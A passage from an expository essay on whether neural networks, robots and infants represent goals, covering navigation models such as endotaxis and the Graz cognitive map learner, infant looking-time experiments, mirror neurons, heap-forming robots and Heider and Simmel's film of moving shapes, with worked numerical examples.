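| Entrance | 0.0019 | 0.0095 | 0.0091 |
| Junction | 0.0095 | 0.0474 | 0.0455 |
| Cheese | 0.0019 | 0.0095 | 0.2091 |
| Right passage | 0.0436 | 0.2182 | 0.0095 |
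| Water | 0.2087 | 0.0436 | 0.0019 |

As a check on one entry, the map cell for the water has an activity of 0.2 × (1 + 0.0436) = 0.2087 when the animal is there. In each column, activity is highest in the cell for the animal's location and falls with distance along the corridors.

When the animal drinks, the water cell's weights take on the pattern in the first column. For simplicity, let them equal it exactly. Afterwards, the water cell multiplies each map cell's activity by the stored weight and adds up the results. In the right passage this comes to

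0.0019 × 0.0095 + 0.0095 × 0.0474 + 0.0019 × 0.0095 + 0.0436 × 0.2182 + 0.2087 × 0.0436 = 0.0191

At the cheese, the same sum is only 0.0017. A second goal cell learns the location of the cheese in the same way. Multiplied by 1,000, the two signals are:

| Place | Water cell | Cheese cell |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| Junction | 6.4 | 20.8 |
| Cheese | 1.7 | 46.0 |
| Right passage | 19.1 | 6.4 |
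| Water | 45.6 | 1.7 |

At the junction, an animal following the water cell compares values of 1.7 at the entrance, 1.7 at the cheese and 19.1 in the right passage, so it goes right. If it follows the cheese cell, the highest neighbouring value is 46.0, on the left, so it goes left, although no weight has changed. The signal meets the definition of a goal representation, and it does more than the thermostat's dial because it also determines which of several routes the animal takes.

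The signal depends on connections, not straight-line distance. If the cheese were just across a wall from the water, the water signal at the cheese would still be 1.7. The network can therefore steer around the kind of dead end that traps the heading controller.

### How far the signal reaches

The water signal in the example drops by more than half with each step, so random variation in neural activity soon hides the difference between neighbouring places. When this noise was 1 percent of the strongest signal, Zhang and colleagues found that navigation was perfect up to about nine steps. A higher gain extends the range, but beyond a critical value the signal no longer follows distance. In the mouse labyrinth, the critical gain was 0.38 and the highest useful gain was 0.34.

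Within these limits, the simulated animal reached targets in the labyrinth about 100 times faster than by moving at random. The network also learned the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, by treating each arrangement of discs as a place. It solved the four-disc version about ten times faster than random moves would, but still took more than the minimum of 15 moves.

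Changes in the map also redirect the animal. In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues added a shortcut across a ring of 14 places. Once the animal had used it, the route from one place to the nearest target shrank from five steps to three, with no change in the goal cell's weights. Removing a link is harder because the basic rule never weakens a map connection. With an added rule for forgetting, the network took several hundred steps to forget a closed shortcut.

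Zhang and colleagues assume that each place already has its own point cell when the animal arrives. Their network also needs a "mode switch" to select which goal cell the animal follows, and they explicitly leave open how or why the animal chooses.

### Planning as geometry

Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024), in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, describe a network that learns to predict what it will observe after each action. Their group, at Graz University of Technology, calls it a cognitive map learner. It assigns every observation a position in an abstract space and every action a step in that space:

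predicted next position = current position + step for the action

If the prediction is wrong, the rule adjusts both the action's step and the new observation's position to reduce the error. Suppose the current position is 0, the action's step is 1, and the next observation has position 3. The prediction is 1 and the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 for both adjustments, the step grows to 1.2 and the observation moves to 2.8. Repeating the update brings both to 2.

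In the full network, a position has 1,000 or more coordinates, each the activity of one unit. Every unit needs its own error signal, which it can get by comparing its predicted activity with its next actual activity, so no error has to pass backwards through several layers.

To choose an action, the network calculates its usefulness as

usefulness = (target position − current position) · (step for the action)

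The dot stands for the scalar product, which is large when the two arrows point the same way. Suppose the target on a square grid is two steps east and one step north. East scores 2, north 1, south −1 and west −2, so the network selects east. If a wall blocks the way, a separate module rules out east and the network selects north. If an experimenter moves the target to three steps north and one west, north scores 3 and the network selects it without having to learn anything new.

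This also works where there is no physical space, because random arrows in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If a route takes three different actions, the arrow to the target is roughly the sum of their three steps. Each step has a large scalar product with that arrow, while an unrelated action has a product close to zero. If each step has length 1, the target is about √3 away, by Pythagoras' theorem. Learning produces a compromise, because the actions can't all be perpendicular: the steps for going through a door and coming back must cancel out.

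### How well the geometric method works

On a random network of 32 places, the Graz model needed an average of 3.480 actions to reach a target, while the shortest possible routes averaged 3.401. It had learned from 200 random walks of 32 steps. In a network with four clusters joined by single links, the model averaged 3.651 actions and the shortest routes averaged 3.644.

Stöckl and colleagues found the shortest routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method that searches a complete map. They call the comparison "a bit unfair" to their model, which has to learn the map first. But the model also gets help from the outside module, which specifies the actions available at each place. Each action in these tests crosses one link in one direction, so the available actions amount to a list of the links that lead out of that place.

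The grid experiments are better evidence that the model learns something general. The same four actions were available everywhere on the grid, except where an edge blocked them, and training consisted of 22 sequences of three moves. In one test, the Graz model found a shortest route of four moves, three of which it had never tried from those places. It could do this because a step east has the same effect everywhere on the grid. The endotaxis network can't find such routes, because it connects only places the animal has already walked between.

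Stöckl and colleagues also used the model to control a simulated four-legged body with eight motorised joints. After 300 trials of random movement, the model could steer the body to points 20 metres away, ending less than half a metre from them on average. With the same weights, it then made the body flee from a "predator" and chase "prey". For fleeing, the experimenters kept setting the target 5 metres away in the direction opposite the predator. For chasing, they set it to the prey's position. The difference between the two behaviours lay in the two target coordinates that the experimenters' program supplied, although an observer might see fear in one video and hunger in the other.

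### A shallow network and a deep one

Researchers at Accenture Labs applied the Graz design to a wheeled robot in a simulated arena 30 metres square. In *Mapless mobile robot navigation at the edge using self-supervised cognitive map learners* (2024), they compared the design with a deep Q-network, which has several layers and learns how much future reward each action is likely to bring. They trained the Q-network with either a simple reward for being near the target or a tailored one that also favoured short paths.

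| | Shallow map learner | Deep Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | 4,608 | 4,874 |
| Arithmetic operations per decision | 9,464 | 9,472 |
| Training steps until performance levelled off | About 20,000 | About 60,000 (simple reward) or 130,000 (tailored reward) |

The parameter counts in the first row are similar because the researchers deliberately matched them. The training figures measure distance from the target for the shallow network and reward for the deep one. After training, the shallow network got about as close to its targets as the deep network with the simple reward, but not as close as the deep network with the tailored reward. When the shallow network's training included a preference for unvisited places, its paths were about as short as those of the deep network with the tailored reward.

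The task suits the shallow network because it receives the robot's coordinates and the target's, so in an empty arena it only has to learn which way each of its eight actions moves the robot. It still reached its targets when the researchers added 100 or 200 obstacles after training. Like the heading controller, it has no memory of obstacles, and it sometimes got stuck when there were 300 or 400.

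The shallow network receives the target as an input, so it can switch to a new target as soon as that input changes. The deep network, as described, receives only the robot's position and learns the target through the reward during training, so it would presumably have to be retrained for a new one.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Later models build maps that are closer to what neuroscientists find in the brain. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) describes an agent that uses local Hebbian-like rules to organise memories of single episodes into a map as it explores a grid world it can only partly observe.

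Danieli and Lepperød (2026), in *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, simulate an agent that receives no visual input. It tracks its position from its own movements and adds a new place cell whenever it enters unfamiliar territory. Collisions and rewards each send out a broadcast signal, modelled on chemicals such as dopamine, and tag the active place cells by the rule

weight change = μ × u × (k − w)

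where u is the place cell's activity, k is the broadcast signal and w is the strength of the tag. If the agent arrives where it used to find a reward and gets none, k is low and the tag weakens. The agent then goes back to exploring until it finds the reward elsewhere. Experience can therefore change this agent's target, whereas the Graz model has to receive a new one.

The agent heads for the average position of its reward-tagged cells. This works for a single reward, but with two rewards in separate rooms, the average could lie in the wall between them. Danieli and Lepperød also supplied both the algorithm that searches the map for a path and the outside trigger that permits the agent to seek the reward. When they added a wall during a run, the agent reached the reward again in 55 of 64 runs. In a separate comparison, they let rewards and collisions shift and sharpen the responses of nearby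 place cells. The changes near walls improved navigation more than those near rewards.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, extend the Graz model so that it can generate routes without moving. After choosing an action, the model uses its own prediction as the next observation. Adding noise to each choice produces different routes to the same target. Lin and colleagues call this "goal-directed imagination", which is reasonable if it means running through actions without carrying them out, but the model provides no evidence of anything like a mental image. When the target changes, the model needs no extra time to replan, while the search algorithms they compared it with have to start again. It still has trouble with U-shaped obstacles, and escaping one may take more noise, which can make the routes less stable.

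The model can also work with targets other than places, such as an arrangement of building blocks or an empty board. Lin and colleagues trained it to take apart silhouettes made of five blocks. It then took apart new silhouettes made of eight blocks, and it could build a chosen silhouette by adding blocks.

A spiking network in *Context-Aware Evidence-Gated Plasticity for Multi-Goal Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* has separate groups of neurons for the current position and the current target. Both groups send signals to neurons for the four directions of movement. The network learns from reward, but it accumulates weight changes before applying them.

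### Where the target comes from

| System | What stands for the target | What sets it | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed adaptive control | Nothing separate from the stored routes | Reaching a target causes the robot to save a route | No target state to change |
| Endotaxis | The goal cell that the animal is following | Finding the resource sets its location; an unexplained switch selects the cell | New route at once |
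| Graz model and its generative version | The target's position in the learned space | An input from outside | New route without learning |
| Shallow navigator | The same | Coordinates from outside | New route without learning |
| Danieli and Lepperød's agent | The average position of reward-tagged cells | Rewards during exploration | New route once the tags have changed |

Except for distributed adaptive control, each system in the table has a state that we can change to send it somewhere else. This doesn't show that the network has preferences of its own. The Graz model learns how to reach a target, but nothing in it favors one target over another. The endotaxis network also learns where the water is, but its builders supplied the water sensor, and the model doesn't include thirst.

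What operates the switch remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues suggest looking for it in real brains, probably starting with insects. Researchers would find the circuit that controls odour-following, then test whether signals unrelated to smell also converge on it. If they do, studying the mechanism that selects among those signals could show how the animal's needs determine where it goes.

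## Networks said to recognise objects and other agents' goals

The endotaxis network has a signal for where its own animal is heading. Researchers make a different kind of claim when they say that a network "identifies" an object or another agent's goal.

Suppose a woman reaches around a bottle to take a cup. Given this scene as input, a network might only predict the path of her hand. It might respond to a feature that usually accompanies a goal, such as which object is closest to her fingers. Or it might represent the goal itself, with an internal state that stands for her having the cup and determines which movements the network predicts. If the bottle moved, this network would predict a different reach towards the same cup. People could say in all three cases that the network had identified her goal, but each case needs its own evidence. Claims about recognising objects are similarly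 ambiguous, and a robot that sorts cylinders is a simpler example.

### Sorting cylinders by driving around them

*Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes Stefano Nolfi's experiment on distinguishing walls from small cylinders with a Khepera, the small robot that Verschure's group also used. Nolfi recorded readings from its six infrared sensors at 20 distances and 180 orientations, then trained networks to label each reading as a wall or a cylinder. Networks with a single layer of connections got 22 percent right, and those with an extra layer of units got 35 percent. Random guessing would get 50 percent, so he presumably counted undecided outputs as wrong. Some failures were inevitable, because the sensors had a short range and none were at the back. But the networks also failed at some very close positions, where the readings were ambiguous.

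Pfeifer and Scheier solved this by having the robot move in a way that made the readings easier to tell apart. They put a Khepera with a gripper in an arena with 15 small cylinders, 1.5 centimetres across, and 15 large ones, 4 centimetres across. The robot had to carry the small ones to a home area and learn to leave the large ones alone. Three built-in processes ran continuously. One drove the robot forward, one turned it away from obstacles, and one turned it slightly towards anything at its side. Together they made the robot circle the cylinders it met, though none of them specified circling.

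Circling keeps the cylinder at almost the same distance and angle, so the sensor readings hardly change. It also makes the robot's turning rate depend on the cylinder's size. Suppose the robot is 5.5 centimetres across, drives at 5 centimetres per second and keeps a gap of 1 centimetre. Its centre is then 4.5 centimetres from the centre of a small cylinder and 5.75 from that of a large one. Dividing speed by distance gives a turning rate of 64 degrees per second around the small cylinder and 50 around the large one, so the robot can tell them apart by its turning rate alone.

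Pfeifer and Scheier measured how much simpler the input became by estimating how many independent dimensions accounted for the non-random variation in six of the sensors. The readings had four dimensions when taken from randomly chosen fixed positions, two during an approach, and one while circling. They argue that even simple Hebbian learning can handle input with such plain regularities.

Whenever the robot lifted a small cylinder, its controller reinforced the sensory and motor activity that had led to the lift. The large cylinders were too heavy to lift, so they brought no reinforcement. This resembles a three-factor rule, with the lift as the broadcast signal that strengthens the link between fast turning and the gripper. At first the robot tried to pick up every cylinder, but over time it stopped doing so with the large ones. Pfeifer and Scheier don't give a success rate.

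### A category or a difference in behaviour

Pfeifer and Scheier consider a robot to have learned to categorise if it comes to react differently to similar situations than it did before. They contrast this with psychological models that have one output unit for each category and count as correct when the right unit becomes active. The sorting robot meets their behavioural standard, and they leave open how it represents what it has learned.

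Their standard doesn't distinguish a category from a direct link between turning rate and gripper. Someone who can tell small cups from large ones can use the difference to pack them or count them. Experimenters could test the robot for this by teaching it to push small cylinders aside instead of lifting them. If it learned this faster because it had already learned to sort, that would suggest an internal state for "small" that several actions can use. If it had to start again, a direct link would be the simpler explanation. They could also offer it a large, hollow cylinder that was light enough to lift, which a robot that relied on turning rate would ignore.

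Pfeifer and Scheier point out that if someone moved all the sensors to one side without changing the network, the robot could no longer sort. This shows that the meaning of the network's signals depends on the body. The robot may still have a category, since a person wearing distorting glasses may misjudge sizes too. On the evidence they report, the robot responds reliably to a feature correlated with size.

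A robot can treat two kinds of object differently without learning during its lifetime. Nolfi then evolved controllers in simulation, copying the 20 networks out of 100 in each generation that kept the robot near a cylinder for longest. The evolved robots stayed near it by moving back and forth and slightly from side to side. On average, the networks with no extra layer did best, so staying near cylinders did not require a separate stage that labelled them.

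### Shapes that jump over a barrier

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long infants look at an event. They repeat the event until the infant loses interest, then change something and see whether the infant looks for longer.

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995), infants watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle and showed either the same jump or a straight path to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was the new movement. In a control condition, the rectangle had stood behind the small circle from the start, so the circle had nothing to jump over. Those infants looked about equally long at both movements.

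*Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) reviews the experiments that followed. In one, the small circle flew in over the rectangle and could have been thrown, so nothing indicated that it moved by itself. Infants of 9 and 12 months still looked longer at the curved path once the rectangle was gone. In another, a screen hid the place where a barrier might have been. When the experimenters removed the screen and there was no barrier, 12-month-olds, but not 9-month-olds, looked longer at the jump, as if they had inferred that a barrier was there.

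Wik combined results from 15 papers covering 1,020 infants. In the experimental conditions, the infants looked longer at the inefficient movement by an average of 0.43 standard deviations, but their looking times did not differ reliably in the control conditions. Wik also found signs of publication bias, so the real effect may be smaller.

Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain the results with a "principle of rational action". On this view, infants relate an action to an end state and to the physical obstacles in the way. They accept the end state as the explanation only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it. Jumping, for example, makes sense only when a rectangle is in the way.

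Gergely and Csibra argue that infants can reason like this without attributing a mind to the circle. Similarly, we can say that a chicken crossed the road to get to the other side, which mentions only an outcome, or that it wanted to be on the other side, which adds a desire. In a 1993 preprint, Gergely and colleagues had credited infants with identifying the agent's goal and taken this as a sign of the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for treating something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. By 1997, according to Wik, Gergely and Csibra accepted that an explanation without mental states fitted equally well.

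Long looks can also be interpreted in more than one way. The psychologist Shari Liu, quoted by OneNeuro (2024), asks whether babies who stare at a floating ball are responding to an unusual sight or to a breach of physics. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) answer that both matter in the title of their meta-analysis, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*. The barrier experiment partly avoids the problem, because the infants looked longer at the movement they had just seen many times. But a movement can be familiar from the session and still be rare in everyday life. Liu and Spelke (2017) suggest that infants may first expect goal-directed actions to have certain visible features, such as moving along a flat surface while facing the goal, and understand efficiency only later.

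### Surprise as prediction error

In 2010, the social psychologist Frank Van Overwalle published a network model to explore how simple a mechanism could produce such results. The network represents the scene as a spatial grid and learns trajectories across it. Van Overwalle measures its "surprise" as the mismatch between the observed movement and the movement the network predicts. The network is recurrent, meaning its units also send signals back to one another, so part of a familiar pattern can activate the rest. It learns by the delta rule, which corrects each connection in proportion to the prediction error at the receiving unit.

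A much smaller toy network shows how far this can go. It has three input units, one for the small circle in its starting position, one for a rectangle in the way and one for a rectangle behind the circle. Two output units predict whether the circle will next enter the square ahead or the square above. The rule is

weight change = μ × (observed − predicted) × input

Surprise is the sum of the absolute values of the two prediction errors. Suppose training continues at each stage until the predictions are right, and then the rectangle disappears.

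| Earlier training | What the network then watches | Prediction without the rectangle | Surprise at the jump | Surprise at the straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Jumps over a rectangle | Ahead 0, above 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight paths in open space | Jumps over a rectangle | Ahead 0.5, above 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight paths in open space and jumps over rectangles | Jumps over a rectangle | Ahead 1, above 0 | 2 | 0 |
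| Straight paths in open space and jumps over rectangles | Jumps with the rectangle behind | Ahead 0.5, above 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the circle and the rectangle always appear together, so each acquires half the weight needed to predict a jump. When the rectangle is removed, half the prediction remains and the straight path is more surprising, whereas infants show the opposite. In the third row, the network already predicts the jump after the earlier training, so watching it changes nothing. Without the rectangle, the network predicts a straight path, and the jump is surprising. In the last row, the jump contradicts the earlier training, and correcting the error leaves the network predicting neither path over the other.

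The last two rows match the infants in the experimental and control conditions, but the toy network has no unit for the large circle and no measure of path length. It predicts movements from similar past scenes. Infants could do the same, since by 12 months they have watched many people walk around furniture. If an experimenter put the large circle directly above the small one, the network would still predict a move straight ahead, whereas an infant who understood the large circle as the goal should expect the small circle to go up.

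With connections in both directions, a jump could also activate the unit for a rectangle. A recurrent network might therefore reproduce the experiment with the screen too, so inferring a hidden barrier isn't decisive evidence of a goal representation either.

The delta rule, like the rule for the endotaxis network's goal cells, is local as long as each output unit can compare the signal it receives from the scene with the prediction from its own connections.

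### Inferring the cheapest action

The main alternative is that the observer works out which goal would make an action efficient. In *'Obsessed with goals'*, Csibra and Gergely call this an inverse problem that can't be solved without further assumptions, because the same movement is compatible with many goals. Bayesian inverse planning models use probability theory to infer the goal from the action, on the assumption that agents tend to choose efficient actions.

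Suppose the woman from the first example could be reaching for the cup or for a phone, and both are equally likely beforehand. Her hand has taken a path that is 1 centimetre longer than necessary if she wants the cup and 4 centimetres longer if she wants the phone. If the probability of a path falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, for each wasted centimetre, then

odds of cup to phone = exp(−1) ÷ exp(−4) = exp(3), or about 20 to 1

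The model therefore gives the cup a probability of about 95 percent. If the bottle moves, it recalculates the cost of each path and predicts a new movement towards the same cup. It represents goals as goals, but only because the modeller supplied a list of possible goals and a way to calculate costs.

Powers and Plaut, in *Learning the goal-structure of actions in a connectionist network without inverse planning*, object that it isn't clear where knowledge of the possible goals comes from. Their network is given no list of goals and learns to predict actions from regularities in past visual experience. They compared it with people who used a computer mouse to predict trajectories. Both began with a bias towards efficient motion and quickly adjusted to the trajectories they observed. The pattern of adjustment indicated sensitivity to "sub-goals" that the network had not been given.

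This is good evidence that an expectation of efficiency can come from learning. It is weaker evidence that the network represents sub-goals, because the network could base its predictions on regularities in the paths without having a state that represents a path's destination. Plaut's networks usually learn by backpropagation, the method behind most large AI systems. If this one does too, its learning rule isn't local, whereas Van Overwalle's is.

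The infant data have not settled whether the expectation is learned. Schingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and colleagues (2024) found in *Infants expect an agent to choose a goal* that infants of 14 to 16 months looked more towards whichever of two identical outcomes took less effort to reach, and that visual salience didn't explain this. The result is consistent with infants calculating effort, but they may instead have learned that people usually take the nearer of two similar things. *Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* reports that even 4-month-olds are sensitive to irrational actions in some settings, which could be innate or come from early experience. A better test would use an obstacle that requires a kind of detour the infant has never seen. The efficiency account predicts the right expectation on the first trial, whereas infants relying on a learned regularity would have to generalise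 from something similar.

### Cells that respond to doing and seeing

In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma found cells in the premotor cortex of macaque monkeys that fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw someone else do so. A popular interpretation of these mirror neurons is that we recognise another person's goal by matching the action we see to our own way of performing it.

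The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that such cells come from ordinary associative learning. When an infant grasps a toy and watches her hand, a motor cell for grasping and a visual cell for the sight of grasping are active together. A Hebbian rule strengthens the connection between them. After many repetitions, the sight alone activates the motor cell, and someone else's hand looks similar enough to have the same effect. For actions we can't see ourselves perform, such as smiling, the paired experience can come from mirrors or adults who imitate the infant.

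Heyes's account requires the sight of grasping to predict the infant's own grasping, not just to coincide with it sometimes. A plain Hebbian rule strengthens the connection at every coincidence, whether or not the sight predicts the action. An error-correcting rule like the one in the toy network can keep the connection weak if the infant sees grasping just as often when she isn't doing it.

In 2007, Catmur, Walsh and Heyes tested whether experience could change the match between the movements people see and their own motor responses. They trained adults to move their little finger when they saw an index finger move, and the other way round. Before training, watching an index finger move made the observer's own index-finger muscle more excitable. After training, the pattern reversed. This shows that paired experience can reshape mirror responses in adults, though it doesn't prove that infants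 acquire them this way.

Researchers also disagree about whether mirror neurons encode goals. In 2001, Umiltà and colleagues reported that some of them still fired when a screen hid the end of a grasp, as long as the monkey knew there was an object behind it. In 2008, Umiltà's group recorded from motor cells in monkeys trained to use two kinds of pliers, one that gripped food when the hand closed and one that gripped it when the hand opened. Many of the cells fired when the pliers gripped, whichever way the hand was moving. The screen result could have an associative explanation, because the monkey could have learned to respond to the sight of an object followed by a hand reaching behind the screen. The pliers result is stronger evidence that activity follows an outcome rather than a hand movement, but it concerns the monkey's own actions.

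Hebbian pairing can explain why a cell responds to both doing and seeing an action, but this associative account is compatible with the cell encoding either a goal or a movement. If a motor cell already encodes "take hold of the food", linking it to vision gives it a new trigger without changing what it encodes. If it encodes a finger movement, the same learning makes it respond to the sight of a finger movement. We have to find out separately which of the two it encodes.

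Matching also can't explain every case in which infants seem to recognise goals. *Goal representation in the infant brain* reports that infants encode the goals of actions they can't perform. In *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, Woo (2023) found that 3-month-olds who could not yet reach for objects treated other people's reaches as directed at an object or a place, but not when the actor's movements were passive. Liu (2019) found that infants of the same age looked longer at inefficient reaches if the hand changed the object on contact. This preference disappeared when there was a short gap in space and time between the action and its effect.

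Experience of acting may still help infants understand others' actions. Wik describes a study by Skerry and colleagues in which some infants of about this age wore Velcro gloves that let them pick up a ball. Only those infants later looked longer at inefficient reaches. *Human infants' perception and understanding of others' actions* (2025) calls the field "somewhat stagnant" and recommends treating motor experience as one part of a larger developing system.

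### Evidence for each claim

To show that an observer predicts a movement, it is enough to show that its expectations are right before the movement ends, preferably for paths it hasn't seen. *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events* (Elsner and Adam, 2021) reports that infants from about 6 months look towards the end point of an action before the hand gets there, mainly when the action is familiar. Researchers call these looks "goal-predictive", but infants could make them just by knowing where a hand usually ends up.

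To show that a network responds to a feature correlated with a goal, experimenters have to separate that feature from the path. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly grasped one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it followed a new path to the original toy. A network that only continued familiar paths would show the opposite pattern. But a network that had linked the hand with the original toy would show the same pattern as the infants, without any state representing what the hand was meant to achieve. *The early origins of goal attribution in infancy* argues that young infants attribute goals even to unfamiliar objects if these reach the same end in varied ways and have a noticeable effect. A network could also respond to those two cues as features correlated with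 a goal.

A system that represents a goal as a goal should form correct expectations, or act suitably, when both the obstacles and the means change. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* describes 18-month-olds who watched an adult try and fail to do something, then carried out the intended act. In another experiment, adults pulled apart a barbell-shaped object with their hands. Children were given an oversized version that they couldn't grip in the same way, and they held one end between their knees. Copying the adult's movements would not have produced this, although the experimenters need to rule out that the object itself suggested pulling.

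*Goal-Directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Extended Active Inference* describes a network that comes closer to this standard than the toy network does. As a movement unfolds, the network estimates both the rest of the path and the goal, including goal positions that weren't in its training data. Before it receives any movement data, it predicts that the agent will reach for a goal position, because that was the most common case in training. The same network can also plan movements towards a goal, which is significant because the ability to predict doesn't guarantee the ability to control. *Mechanistic Foundations of Goal-Directed Control* (2026) notes that infants can predict the outcomes of actions before they reliably use those predictions to choose what to do.

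Researchers can test such a goal estimate in an artificial network by overwriting it halfway through an observed movement while leaving the sensory input unchanged. If the predicted path then bent towards the new goal, and still went around an obstacle that wasn't there in training, the estimate would be functioning as a goal representation. If the path stayed the same, the network would be producing the estimate alongside its prediction without using it to make that prediction.

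## How observers read goals into simple machines

Overwriting a goal estimate requires access to the network, but most people who watch a robot see only its behaviour. Many of them describe its goals anyway. Such a description can be very different from the mechanism that produces the behaviour, as a group of robots from Zurich shows.

### Robots that seem to tidy up

In 1996, Marinus Maris and René te Boekhorst reported on small wheeled robots that pushed scattered Styrofoam cubes into heaps. Pfeifer and Bongard's *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* (2006) describes each robot as having two infrared sensors, one at the front left and one at the front right. The robot turned away from anything close to either side and otherwise drove straight ahead. Three or four robots eventually pushed most of the cubes into two or three clusters and left a few against the walls. To an onlooker, they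 seemed to be cleaning up. They were nicknamed the Swiss robots, a joke about the Swiss liking for tidiness, and the roboticist Koh Hosoda still described their behaviour as "tidying-up" in 2026.

The heaps depended on a blind spot between each robot's two sensors, which were further apart than the length of a cube. A cube straight ahead triggered neither sensor, so the robot pushed it along. When another cube came up on one side, the robot turned away and left the first cube next to it. Maris and te Boekhorst's title attributes the heaps to "behavioral error", which fits if the robots were supposed to turn away from everything.

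Moving the left sensor towards the middle stopped the heaps from forming. The robots then turned away from cubes straight ahead instead of pushing them, although the program and the arena were the same. They stopped making heaps when they became better at detecting cubes, which is hard to explain if they were trying to collect them. Stopping alone doesn't prove that they had no wish to tidy, since a person who wants to tidy a room may also stop if blindfolded.

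The heaps can grow without any robot storing the idea of a heap. Song, Kim and Shell, in *Self-Organized Clustering of Square Objects by Multiple Robots*, test a theory that compares how many objects robots remove from clusters of a given size n with how many they add:

g(n) = removals from clusters of size n ÷ additions to clusters of size n

The theory predicts that the cubes will end up in a single cluster if g(n), the ratio of cubes removed to cubes added at clusters of n cubes, keeps falling as n rises. For example, if robots remove eight cubes for every ten they add at clusters of four, but only two for every ten at clusters of ten, the large clusters grow at the expense of the small ones once no loose cubes are left. Song and colleagues found that g(n) fell in this way for five of the six combinations of robots they tried.

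In 1994, Beckers and colleagues used groups of one to five robots to gather circular pucks into clusters. The average time to finish fell as the group grew from one robot to three, then rose with four and five, because the robots got in each other's way more often and could break up existing clusters. A single robot could also do the job, though an observer might have described the group of three as cooperating.

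The walls also show how much of the goal comes from the observer. According to Song and colleagues, Maris and te Boekhorst counted cubes against a wall as "lost", but they were lost only from the viewpoint of someone who wanted heaps in the open. A wall was just another thing that could trigger the robots' sensors. When Song and colleagues ran a simple push-and-turn program on their own robots, most clusters formed along the boundary in all three trials. Someone who saw only those trials could reasonably have concluded that the robots were clearing the middle of the floor.

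### Designer, machine and observer

Clancey (1989), in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling*, separates three things that descriptions of robots often mix: the designer's assumptions about the world, the machine's interaction with its environment, and the observer's theories about patterns in the machine's behaviour. The frame-of-reference problem is mistaking a designer's or observer's description for the mechanism. Many AI researchers of the time wrote descriptions of regularities into a program's memory and called them the program's knowledge, and Clancey asks whose knowledge it is.

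One of his examples is AARON, a drawing program by the artist Harold Cohen that produced pictures of people in a garden. A viewer sees figures standing in a space with depth, but the program followed simple constraints on a flat surface, such as finding enough room for the next figure. The depth is therefore part of the viewer's description of the drawing, at least when no part of the program calculated it.

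We can ask the same question about the heap-forming robots. Their designers could know that the sensors were further apart than a cube is long, but the robot had only two sensor readings, two motors and a body that pushed whatever was in front of it. Only the observers, including the designers when they stood back and watched, knew what a heap was, why someone might want the floor clear, and that the cubes belonged together.

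Pfeifer and Bongard go further and write that the robots were not avoiding obstacles, because only observers say so. This is right if "avoiding" implies that the robot classes something as an obstacle, since the same cube could make it turn or not, depending on the angle of approach. But the robots did turn away from objects at their sides, whether or not anyone was watching, and "avoid" can mean only that.

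Clancey also argues, though the three-way distinction does not require it, that no description of a machine is objective, not even the designer's equations, because people always select and interpret. Even so, some descriptions predict better than others. A description that includes the distance between the sensors predicts that moving a sensor will stop heaps from forming, while one that includes only a liking for tidiness does not.

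### A film of two triangles and a disc

People describe goals even when they are watching moving shapes rather than a machine. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people and in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining student wrote almost entirely in geometrical terms, but she called the large triangle "he" near the end.

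Heider and Simmel told a second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of people. In that group, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the "house" for protection or to get away from the fight. Half said that two men were fighting over a woman. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards, and all but two interpreted it as human action. Their stories varied much more, and one involved a prisoner and an executioner.

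Only the first group's descriptions are evidence of what people do unprompted, because the others were told to think of the shapes as people. Heider and Simmel made the film by moving cardboard shapes by hand between exposures, and their own list of scenes includes a fight that the large triangle wins. Viewers who saw a fight were therefore picking up something the film-makers had put into the movements. A viewer can also write that a triangle is angry without believing it. The experiment shows how readily people use intentional vocabulary, but not how often it leads them to a false belief about a mechanism.

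### Cues that prompt talk of goals

The most useful part of Heider and Simmel's study is its analysis of which movements led to which descriptions. When one shape approached another, touched it and stopped just as the other began to move in the same direction, viewers saw the first shape hit the second. When a shape and the door moved together, viewers always saw the shape as moving the door, because the shapes also moved alone and the door never did.

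Other movements were ambiguous. If two shapes travel one behind the other, observers may see the one in front as leading or the one behind as chasing. In the original film, nearly everyone said the large triangle was chasing the other two. In the reversed film, where the pair moved behind the large triangle, four people said the pair was chasing it and five said it was leading them, depending on how they had understood the earlier scenes. Heider and Simmel conclude that we can't identify a motive from the movement alone. Observers could interpret a disc entering a rectangle as hiding, looking for something or giving in to force.

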